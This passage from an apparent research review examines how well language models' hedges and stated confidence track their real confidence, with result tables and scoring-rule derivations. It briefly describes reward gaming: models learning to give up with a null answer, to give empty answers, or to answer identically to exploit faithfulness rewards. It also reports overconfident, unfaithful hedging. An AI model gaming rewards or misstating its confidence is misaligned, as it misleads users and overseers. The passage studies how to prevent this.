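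Wang and colleagues calibrate by swapping words, because a phrase can't be adjusted numerically the way 90% can be lowered to 80%. Their method finds the substitutions that reduce calibration error most while keeping the overall mix of phrases fairly similar. For example, it might change 30% of a model's uses of "likely" to "maybe". On TruthfulQA, such swaps cut the ECE to 0.10 for GPT-4o, 0.04 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.07 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

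People's hedging words can also be miscalibrated. The same method was applied to 2,662 chest X-ray reports by radiologists, with later CT scans as the answer key. The radiologists tended to be overconfident when they wrote "likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly", and individual doctors favoured particular words.

### Answers with no hedge at all

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, November 2024) is an early study of the gap between a model's words and its confidence. GPT-4 judged political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, explained each verdict and gave a score for its uncertainty. A second model, trained on human ratings, scored how assertive each explanation sounded. The rank correlation between certainty and assertiveness was 0.3.

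Ghafouri and colleagues call the first quantity internal certainty, but it was GPT-4's stated score, rescaled using graded answers. The 0.3 therefore compares two things the model wrote in the same reply, and it doesn't show whether either matched the model's intrinsic confidence.

They also asked 467 Americans to rate the assertiveness of four explanations each. The correlation between these ratings and GPT-4's certainty was only 0.15. Much of that weakness arose because GPT-4o had rewritten each explanation into a more assertive and a less assertive version, regardless of GPT-4's original certainty. Among the versions of middling assertiveness, the correlation was still only 0.19. People's ratings agreed fairly well with the scoring model's (a correlation of 0.55 to 0.6), so readers noticed the tone, but they could infer little from it about how certain GPT-4 claimed to be.

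*MetaFaith* tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and measured intrinsic confidence by agreement with 20 further answers. It used the faithfulness score from the first section, which is 1 minus the gap between how decisive a claim sounds and the model's intrinsic confidence in it, and averaged the score so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that never hedges would average 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1, so its faithfulness on each answer equals its intrinsic confidence, which averages 0.5 over all levels from 0 to 1.

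With no instruction about uncertainty, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Most hardly hedged, and their decisiveness stayed near 1 even when their answers to the same question varied widely.

A few scores look wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini both got 0.00 on HaluEval, where the task is to spot false answers. A zero would mean that a model stated every answer with certainty and contradicted it in every repeat, or the reverse. A scoring failure seems much more likely. Without that test, Gemini's average would be 0.46 instead of 0.41, which doesn't change the overall conclusion.

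Liu and colleagues tried four short prompts that asked for uncertainty in different ways. Even with the best prompt for each model and test, the averages rose only to between 0.50 and 0.62. Across the combinations of test and prompt, the rank correlation between average decisiveness and average intrinsic confidence was 0.65 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for an early training stage of Tulu 3, an open model. For the other 14 models it was between −0.22 and 0.23, and never clearly different from zero. If the 0.8 target refers to intrinsic confidence, none of these models met it in words, even though a high correlation is usually easier to reach over averages than over single answers.

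### Prompts that improve faithfulness

Liu and colleagues also tried 12 kinds of more elaborate prompts, including worked examples, step-by-step instructions and promises of a reward. The best raised a model's average faithfulness by about 0.08. Their own method, also called MetaFaith, did better, raising average faithfulness across all the tests by up to 0.30 over no instruction, with little effect on accuracy. In this method, a language model writes a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The prompt describes the model being tested as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and includes examples of hedges.

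An experiment on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works, separated the two factors. The ranges come from prompts written by two different models.

| Model | Simple request for uncertainty | Examples of hedges only | Examples plus claim of self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
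| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

The examples alone account for at least half of each model's gain and about three quarters of Llama's, so part of the original problem may have been that the models used too few different hedges. The claim of self-awareness, which Liu and colleagues stress, also added something for every model. A score of 0.75 still leaves an average gap of 25 points between how sure an answer sounds and how sure the model is.

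People preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time. This suggests that users will tolerate hedging, but it doesn't show that they learn the right probability from it.

Liu and colleagues also report that methods for improving calibration can reduce faithfulness. When simply asked to express uncertainty, four models had faithfulness scores between 0.51 and 0.62 on four tests. With SAR, which gives more weight to the relevant words when estimating uncertainty, the scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.17. But SAR changes how a researcher computes confidence from token probabilities and apparently leaves the model's text alone, so the drop seems to come from the new measure of confidence rather than from worse hedging. FaR provides better evidence that calibration and faithfulness can conflict, because it changes the text by having the model list facts and reflect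 on them before giving its confidence, and its scores were also low, between 0.17 and 0.29.

### Whether models follow a code of their own

All of these scores assign "likely" the value that people give it, but a model might use the word differently. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever its intrinsic confidence was 90%, and only then, a faithfulness score would count every "perhaps" as a large error, even though a reader who knew this could translate the word as 90% and know the model's confidence exactly.

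Liu and Cohan tested for such a code in May 2026, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 question sets. For each hedge a model used on each question set, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence across all the sentences containing that hedge. This average does not depend on human interpretation. If the model has a code, however odd, the average for each hedge should be about the same on every question set. The next table gives some of the averages for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model.

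| Hedge | PopQA | HaluEval | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 66% | 67% | 94% | 96% |
| Likely | 63% | 66% | 92% | 96% |
| Might | 55% | 46% | 87% | 86% |
| Possibly | 50% | 24% | 85% | 86% |

"Likely" corresponded to 63% confidence on PopQA and 96% on SciQ. "Possibly" corresponded to 86% on SciQ, which is higher than "likely" on PopQA. A user who learned what "possibly" meant from SciQ's science questions would overestimate the model's confidence by 36 points when it used the word on PopQA.

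Liu and Cohan summarize this variation by dividing the standard deviation of a hedge's averages by their mean. Over all 11 tests, "likely" has a mean of 82% and a standard deviation of 13 points, so its ratio is 0.16. Each model's ratio, averaged over hedges, ranged from 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B.

They also used each hedge's average from one set of questions to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. When the averages came from the same test, the predictions were off by 8 to 16 points on average, depending on the model. When they came from a different test, the predictions were off by 12 to 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26 points.

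The objection therefore fails in general, because no fixed set of meanings, whether the usual human ones or the model's own, would fit these hedges well across subjects. It still partly holds within a single subject, where a company whose product answers only one kind of question could build a table of what each hedge means. However, a small prediction error is easy to achieve when most of the confidence values are close together.

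For most of the 13 models, whether an answer contained a hedge was a steadier signal than which hedge it contained. If a model ranked its hedges consistently, "likely" would mark more confidence than "possibly" on every test. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.68 or more for 11 of the models, but that calculation counted the absence of a hedge as one more phrase, which usually ranked near the top. When Liu and Cohan left it out, the correlation fell for 11 models, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. Some changes in order are inevitable when hedges are nearly tied, like "probably" and "likely" in the table.

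Even that signal could fail. GPT-5's unhedged sentences on SciQ had an average confidence of 74%, while those with "most likely" averaged 81%.

The system prompt may have made the models look worse than they are. It told them to provide "only your hedged answer", so a model that was sure had a reason to hedge anyway. If it then used "likely" as a default, the average confidence behind "likely" would just follow the difficulty of the test. That fits the finding that, for seven of the 13 models, the average correlation between a hedge's confidence and the model's accuracy on the test was above 0.6.

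Confidence in a hedged sentence is also hard to measure. The judge checked whether each repeated answer was consistent with the whole sentence, including the hedge. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, and its measured confidence was 100%. Repeated answers can hardly contradict such a weak claim. This would raise the confidence measured for the weakest hedges and make the hedges look more alike. The hedge-detection software also counted "often" as a hedge in a sentence about cold oceans, where it describes frequency, not uncertainty.

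These weaknesses cast more doubt on the finding that models barely distinguish between their hedges than on the finding that the same hedge means different things on different tests. Default hedging could also explain the second finding, but the hedges would still be unreliable guides to accuracy, because a word that a model adds by default reflects the subject rather than the particular answer.

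In *MetaFaith*, telling a model that it senses its own uncertainty well raised faithfulness. When Liu and Cohan tried this on four models, the average confidences associated with different hedges moved closer together in all four. This is puzzling because the averages should move apart if hedges fit human readings better. The two papers mostly tested different models, and Liu and Cohan's ordinary prompt already asked for precise hedging, so the comparison isn't exact.

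### How readers respond

The last step is how the reader judges the answer. Steyvers and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, they showed people the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, they controlled the wording, and 179 participants judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Each explanation expressed one of three levels of certainty and had one of three lengths. According to UC Irvine (2025), where the researchers work, the openings ranged from "I am not sure the answer is A" through "somewhat sure" to "sure".

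Readers were significantly less confident after "not sure" than after "somewhat sure", with a similar difference between "somewhat sure" and "sure". Steyvers and colleagues then looked at the cases where the wording matched the model's token-based confidence, so that a doubtful answer came with "not sure". In these cases, readers estimated the models' accuracy more closely and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the ordinary explanations.

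Much of the problem therefore lies in the model's wording rather than in how people read it. Ordinary people can use even a crude three-level hedge if it tracks the model's confidence. In this experiment, the researchers matched the wording to the confidence, which models do badly on their own.

Readers trusted longer explanations more, which worked against the hedges. This extra trust was unfounded, because the model had chosen its answer before it wrote the explanation. Most participants knew little about the subjects and had few other clues to go on. Adding a paragraph of reasoning to a doubtful answer may therefore offset part of the hedge's effect.

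The size of people's overestimates in the first experiment is less certain to generalize. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so they included many more that the models were unsure about than a random sample would. The models answered only 50 to 63% of the chosen questions correctly, so someone used to a more reliable chatbot would naturally guess too high.

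### Causes with evidence and causes without

The best-supported cause is that models often don't hedge when they should. By default, the models in *MetaFaith* wrote decisively whether or not their repeated answers agreed. Answers that vary between repeats are more often wrong, so many wrong answers come with no warning. Hedging when answers vary could fix only part of the problem, because models also repeat some errors every time.

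Prompting a model to hedge can make it sound less confident than it is. Qwen3-32B wrote "likely" on science questions where its confidence averaged 96%, though a typical reader would take the word to mean 70%. Asking for more hedging therefore replaces overstated confidence with understated confidence unless the model also learns which answers to hedge.

Training after pretraining also affects faithfulness. Tulu 3 and the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.1 start from the same pretrained models, but with the best prompts, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu averaged 0.50 for faithfulness and the Llama of the same size averaged 0.61. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training caused the gap, although rewards that favour assertive answers are an obvious candidate.

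Other explanations are plausible but largely untested. Models learn from human writing, and people hedge for many reasons besides doubt. A scientist writes "these results may suggest" out of convention, and a colleague says "I think you might have missed a step" to be polite. A model that imitates such text would hedge where people usually do, regardless of its own confidence. Liu and colleagues mention imitation of human language only as a possible tendency and did not test it.

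A model might also hedge by topic, qualifying its claims about medicine but not those about film directors, because its training text does the same. That could explain why the meaning of "likely" shifts in Liu and Cohan's results, but so could a model using a default word on tests of different difficulty. To test for hedging by topic, one could compare questions from different subjects on which the model's intrinsic confidence is the same. If it hedged on 60% of the medical questions and 10% of the film questions, confidence couldn't explain the difference. A test for politeness could keep the question and the model's confidence the same and vary how sure of themselves the users sound.

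### Judging a long answer by its reader's forecasts

One early remedy measures what readers believe after reading a model's text, instead of interpreting each hedge. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, a reader might use a model's paragraph about Saturn to assign a probability to each possible answer to the question of which of Saturn's moons is the largest. The calibration score is calculated from readers' forecasts over many paragraphs.

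This suits long answers because a hedge matters only as far as it changes the forecast, so nobody has to split the text into claims or give each hedge a value.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, in two stages. First, they collected several drafts on each topic and had another model merge them into one text, with confidence statements that reflected how far the drafts agreed. Llama was trained to write in this style, with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a language model served as the reader and Llama's reward depended on the logarithmic score of the reader's forecast.

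If the text leads the reader to give the right answer a probability of 70%, the penalty is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. At 30%, the penalty is about 1.2. If the text confidently names the wrong moon and the reader gives the right one only 1%, the penalty is about 4.6. A writer can therefore expect a lower penalty if it admits when it is likely to be wrong and avoids hedging too much when it is likely to be right.

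In tests with simulated and human readers, the trained model produced better-calibrated forecasts than versions of Llama trained for factual accuracy, with similar accuracy. Calibration also improved on scientific and biomedical questions and on biographies, which were not part of the training.

The method rewards calibration rather than faithfulness, as Liu and Cohan point out about this line of work. It scores only the left-hand side of the equation for the film director, so it does not penalize an unfaithful hedge that happens to correct the model's overconfidence. The reader in training was also a single language model, which interpreted each phrase in only one way. Percentages avoid most of that difficulty, but Ana and Ben will still form different forecasts when the trained model writes "likely".

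## How training distorts stated confidence and how it can correct it

Band and colleagues changed how a small model hedged by changing its training reward. Most language models learn from rewards that ignore stated confidence, and some of those rewards favour answers that sound sure.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test awards 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering and nothing by declining, so it should always answer. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

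If a wrong answer costs *k* points, as in the experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, answering pays only when *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above some probability *t*, set *t* equal to *k*/(1 + *k*) and solve for the penalty:

*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

That gives a penalty of 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper written mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that tests that don't deduct points for wrong answers encourage models to keep guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks it surveys, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. The cautious model declines the other 40, while the guesser answers them and gets 4 right. The guesser scores 64 and the cautious model 60, even though the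 guesser gave 36 false answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guesser would score 28 and the cautious model would still score 60.

The paper proposes adding the penalty to established benchmarks and printing the threshold in the instructions. (It gives the penalty for 75% as 2 points, but 2 points corresponds to a threshold of 67%.)

It also explains why so many guesses are wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that its training text never mentioned. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the text is a good estimate of how often a question will be about one that never appears. If that share is 20%, a pretrained model should give wrong dates for at least about 20% of birthdays. This result assumes that the model's probabilities match how often things occur in text, which is different from its stated confidence being calibrated.

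The grading argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A benchmark that scores only the answer gives "Jupiter, 10% sure" the same point as "Jupiter, 99% sure". Such scoring doesn't push the stated confidence up or down, so other parts of training determine it.

The evidence is also indirect, because the paper relies on proofs and a survey of benchmarks and does not train any model under a different grading rule. Developers can penalize wrong answers in training even if public leaderboards do not, so the influence of leaderboards on finished models remains an assumption. The paper concedes that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, since some errors matter more than others and a model can also express doubt by hedging or asking a question.

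### What preference training rewards

Preference training can raise confidence directly. In 2023, OpenAI published plots of GPT-4's calibration before and after reinforcement learning, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints. The plots compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options A to D with how often those options were right. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

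Those plots cover one old model, and they show its token probabilities rather than its stated confidence. They also can't show which part of the training made calibration worse. Better evidence about the cause comes from the finding that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

Even a weak preference for assertive wording among human raters could have a large effect. In a standard reward model, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. Suppose raters who can't tell which answer is right choose the more assertive one 60% of the time. Assertive wording then raises the score of every such answer by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

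Preference training usually also penalizes the model for drifting from its original behaviour. If that penalty has weight β, the best policy multiplies the odds of assertive wording by

e^(0.41/β)

With β at 0.1, the odds of an assertive answer rise by a factor of nearly 60, so a model that was assertive half the time becomes assertive about 98% of the time. Real training stops short of the best policy, and raters will mark down an assertive answer if they spot an error in it. But the bonus remains when raters can't check the answer, which is also when a wrong answer does the most harm.

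*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes overconfidence to preference training, as well as to fine-tuning that makes the model's probabilities more extreme. The two effects are hard to tell apart in a finished chat model.

### Rewarding correct answers alone

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question, but for two thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the paragraphs containing those facts.

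After ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 40% to 63%, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six tests of other kinds, accuracy barely moved from 53%, but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In the MIT EECS article *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, Puri says that this training "actively hurts" calibration, which matches the results on the six other tests but not on HotpotQA.

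The same rise in confidence probably explains both results. When a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which comes to about 93% before training and 100% after it on both sets of questions. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed on HotpotQA because accuracy rose even more than confidence did, and it widened on the other tests because only confidence rose.

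Part of the seven-point rise may come from a difference in how the researchers asked for confidence. The original model stated its confidence as part of its reply, while the trained model completed a sentence that the researchers added after its answer.

The effect also varies between models. When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, ordinary training raised ECE by only 0.02 on HotpotQA and 0.01 on the other tests. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on mathematics. The model's accuracy on a set of very hard problems rose from 29% to 36%, while its average confidence stayed at about 92%. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't fix overconfidence, but the evidence that it worsens calibration is mixed.

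### Rewarding calibration as well

The remedy in *Beyond Binary Rewards* is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence *c* after its answer, and the reward subtracts the squared error of that number:

reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns 1 at 100% confidence and 0.75 at 50%. A wrong answer earns nothing at 0% confidence, −0.25 at 50% and −1 at 100%.

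If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*²

The amount subtracted from *p* is the expected Brier penalty, which equals (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Substituting that leaves

*p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

The second term is zero only when *c* = *p*, so the average reward is highest, at *p*², when the model reports its confidence honestly. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model is still rewarded for accuracy. With honest confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0, which is less than an honest attempt with any chance of success earns on average.

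Small errors in confidence, however, reduce the reward very little. A model that states 95% confidence when the true probability is 90% loses an average of 0.0025 per answer, far less than the difference in reward between a right answer and a wrong one. The reward therefore discourages gross overconfidence much more strongly than errors of a few percentage points.

The correctness term is essential. When Damani and colleagues removed it and rewarded only a small squared error, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but left its accuracy at zero.

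### Why a logarithmic penalty can backfire

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it can bring back the incentive to give up. With that penalty, the reward is

*z* + *z* ln *c* + (1 − *z*) ln(1 − *c*)

and a model that honestly states *c* = *p* can expect

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

If a model earns 1 point for a correct answer plus the natural log of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, an honest attempt with probability *p* of being correct has an expected reward of *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.2, this is 0.20 − 0.32 − 0.18, or about −0.30. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0 + ln 1 = 0, which is more than the expected reward for an honest attempt whenever *p* is below about 0.65.

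The cause is the size of the penalty for a correct answer given at low confidence. If a model honestly states 1% confidence and its answer is correct, it gains 1 point for correctness but loses 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. The Brier penalty for the same answer is 0.98, so the model still gains 0.02 overall. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper rule with a bounded penalty works, as long as the reward for correctness is large enough.

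A guessing game demonstrated the problem. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next one. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong, and state 0% confidence. A model trained with the Brier penalty predicted correctly 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. One trained with the logarithmic penalty answered −1 almost every time.

On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version didn't collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version, and its calibration was slightly worse. The game's instructions mentioned the option of giving up, but the HotpotQA prompt did not, so the model may never have given up often enough to learn that doing so increased its reward.

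### How well the calibration reward worked

For each question, the model wrote 32 responses, each containing reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a stated confidence. Training reinforced the responses whose reward was above the average for that question. The table gives the results on HotpotQA.

| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
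|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Correctness reward, second model that predicts correctness | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Correctness reward, then calibration reward for the confidence part only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Half a point for declining to answer | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 |
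| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. It also improved discrimination, although the ordinary model's token probabilities ranked answers slightly better. Rescaling those probabilities on held-out answers might have matched RLCR on HotpotQA, but this requires access to the probabilities.

The model trained for calibration in a separate, later stage had a low ECE but hardly any discrimination. It had apparently learned to state lower numbers without learning which answers were more likely to be wrong. It started from the model that nearly always stated 90% or more, so training had few low values to reinforce. RLCR started from the pretrained model and learned to use the whole scale.

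Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip its written analysis, ECE rose only to 0.09, and the responses were less than half as long. Adding the analysis to the ordinary model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The item-level correlation remained low. A Brier score of 0.21 at 62% accuracy implies a correlation of at least about 0.33, and with calibration this good, the true correlation can't be much higher. RLCR corrected the scale of the model's stated confidence, but that confidence was still only modestly informative about which answers were wrong.

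Still, when the model answered a question several times, weighting each answer by its stated confidence was more accurate than a simple majority vote.

### Training a model to hold back doubtful answers

Wu and colleagues trained a model with a reward that included a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for wrong answers. Each mathematics problem came with a random threshold *t* and the instruction to answer only if confidence was above it. In preliminary runs, the model learned to decline more often, but the threshold had little effect on its behavior. It declined too often even at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty.

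They blame the noise from constantly changing thresholds. The size of the penalty may also have contributed, because it reaches 99 points at a threshold of 99% and has no upper limit. The failure is therefore evidence against this training reward, but not against using the penalty to grade tests.

Their second method has the model state a confidence *c*, and software withholds the answer if *c* is below the threshold. They also rescaled the points, so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a withheld one 2*t* − 1. The best choice at each threshold stays the same. An answer stated at confidence *c* appears at every threshold up to *c* and is missing at every threshold above it, so its average reward over all thresholds is

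*c*(2*z* − 1) + ∫ (2*t* − 1) d*t*, with *t* running from *c* to 1

The integral equals *c* − *c*², which leaves 2*cz* − *c*². Since *z* is 0 or 1, this equals *z* − (*c* − *z*)², the RLCR reward. Using this reward is therefore equivalent to testing the stated confidence against every threshold at once.

This version worked much better. The next table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The calibration error is a smoothed form of ECE that does not use bins.

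| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Wu and colleagues emphasize that their small model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-5's does. The comparison favours the small model because it had trained on thousands of mathematics problems with this reward, while GPT-5 was only prompted. AUROC also depends on how many problems a model finds easy, hard or impossible, so it isn't as independent of accuracy as they suggest.

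The model trained with the confidence reward had a Brier score of 0.161 on BeyondAIME, which implies an item-level correlation of at least 0.57. On the easier problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the same model had an AUROC of 0.955 and an accuracy of 75.5%. If its confidence scores follow the bell curves used earlier for the discriminative gap, the correlation is about 0.79, just below the 0.8 target. But that year's exam has only 30 problems, so the result mostly shows that the model's confidence separated problems it could solve from those it couldn't.

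A separate network, called a "critic", did even better on BeyondAIME, with a calibration error of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.88. Some kinds of reinforcement learning train a critic to predict the reward from the model's text, and here that prediction was an estimate of the chance of success. The estimate isn't part of the model's answer, so users see it only if the developer displays it.

Wu and colleagues also trained models to state a confidence for each step of a solution. Only the final answer was graded, so they had to combine the step confidences into one number. Multiplying them hides overconfidence, since ten steps at 80% give a reasonable-looking 11% for the whole answer. If the lowest confidence is used instead, the model has to give at least one step 11% to get the same result. To test how well the confidences separated right steps from wrong ones, they had GPT-5 grade the steps. AUROC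 rose from 0.62 before training to 0.74 with multiplication and 0.79 with the lowest confidence.

### Learning confidence from repeated attempts

Other methods skip the reward and give the model target numbers to imitate. Ni, Bi and colleagues, in *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration*, presented one called EliCal at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. It trains a small add-on to predict confidence in two stages:

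1. The model answers each question 20 times, and the add-on learns to predict how often those answers agree with the model's most probable one. This needs no answer key.
2. The add-on learns to predict the model's accuracy from a much smaller set of graded questions.

According to an earlier version of the paper, *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, both stages minimize the squared error of the prediction and leave the model's original parameters fixed. With grades for only 1,000 of the roughly 568,000 training questions, EliCal reached about 98% of the alignment between confidence and accuracy that it reached with grades for all of them.

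The first stage trains the model to state its intrinsic confidence, which is a kind of faithfulness, and the second trains it to be calibrated. Needing fewer graded answers helps in fields such as medicine, where an expert has to check each answer. It matters less for the trivia questions in this study, which came with answer keys.

EliCal's add-on computes its number from the model's activations before the model has written anything, so the number is not a stated confidence. Like Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe, the add-on can't distinguish between different answers to the same question.

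Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence as a number. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and its target confidence for each question was 5% if none of the ten answers were right, 95% if all were, and in between otherwise. Cacioli describes these targets as self-consistency, but they count correct answers rather than matching ones, so the method needs an answer key and teaches the model its success rate.

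Cacioli preregistered the plan, including a rule to train only on questions where the most common answer was right. After training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. The rule had removed nearly all the questions with low confidence targets, so almost every remaining target was 95%, and the model learned to output 95% every time.

Cacioli then dropped the rule, an unplanned change, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in random order stayed at 0.501, so the improvement didn't come merely from practice with the format. After the change, the model in practice stated only two confidence values, 95% and 5%. It was right on 77% of the questions where it stated 95% and on 22% of those where it stated 5%.

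This is mainly a gain in discrimination, with an item-level correlation of about 0.55. Calibration is still off by 18 points when the model states 95% and by 17 points when it states 5%, though reading those values as 77% and 22% would correct most of the error. Accuracy stayed at 50%. Training on the model's own wrong answers can't be the only reason for the drop in accuracy, because accuracy had fallen just as far when the training set contained no wrong answers. The result comes from an unplanned analysis of one small model, and Cacioli says it needs replication.

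### Training for faithfulness

The reward can also target intrinsic confidence, measured by how much a model's repeated answers agree. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state a numerical confidence after each sentence. They mainly rewarded the models for matching each number to their intrinsic confidence, with smaller rewards for correctness, calibration and format. Liu also led *MetaFaith*, which used prompts to pursue the same goal.

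Their addition is to ask the model how faithful its own numbers are. Let *F* be the share of sentences whose stated confidence falls within a set distance of intrinsic confidence, and let *G* be the model's guess at *F*. The accuracy of the guess is

*Z* = 1 − (*G* − *F*)²

Training then multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + *Z*, but only for responses that were more faithful than the group's average. Suppose two responses each have an *F* of 0.9, which is 0.2 above the average. If the model guessed 0.9 for the first, *Z* is 1 and the signal doubles to 0.40. If it guessed 0.2 for the second, *Z* is 0.51 and the signal is about 0.30. Training therefore favours faithful responses whose faithfulness the model guessed accurately.

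Liu and colleagues report that this improves results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning while preserving accuracy and calibration. But the multiplier is never below 1, so it also gives faithfulness more weight than standard training does, even when the guesses are useless. Comparing the method with a constant multiplier of the same average size would isolate the value of the guesses.

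A model can exploit a faithfulness reward because training can change its intrinsic confidence as well as the confidence it states. If it learns to give the same answer every time, stating 100% is perfectly faithful even when the answer is wrong. The rewards for correctness and calibration discourage this.

In a second stage, another language model turns the numbers into words. It receives the answer and a list of hedges suited to each sentence's confidence, and rewrites the text for a particular audience or style. Human judges preferred the results to those of the strongest rival method 96% of the time, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. As with *MetaFaith*, that preference doesn't show that readers infer the right probabilities.

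### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

A model calibrated only on questions like those in its training is of limited use. The table shows how training affected stated confidence on tests unlike the training questions. For RLCR, "without" means the same model trained only for correctness, and for the other two it means the model before training. The calibration error is ECE for RLCR and smoothed ECE for Wu and colleagues.

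| Method and training questions | New test | Calibration error without | With | AUROC without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, HotpotQA | Average of six tests | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| RLCR, mathematics | Average of five tests | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Wu and colleagues, mathematics | SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Cacioli without the rule, trivia | MMLU (general knowledge) | – | – | 0.54 | 0.62 |

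Every method improved on its starting point, so the models learned something more general than the training questions, but the remaining errors are large. MIT EECS reports that RLCR reduced calibration error by up to 90%, which matches the drop from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA. On the six new tests, RLCR reduced the error by a little over half, and the model's stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points.

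On SimpleQA, the model that Wu and colleagues trained got only 6% of the questions right, yet its stated confidence averaged about 52%. Its calibration suffered because it had learned confidence levels that suited mathematics problems, many of which it could solve, and it didn't lower them nearly enough for a subject where it knew almost nothing. Wu and colleagues call its calibration comparable to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a calibration error of 0.45, but GPT-5's error was only 0.10.

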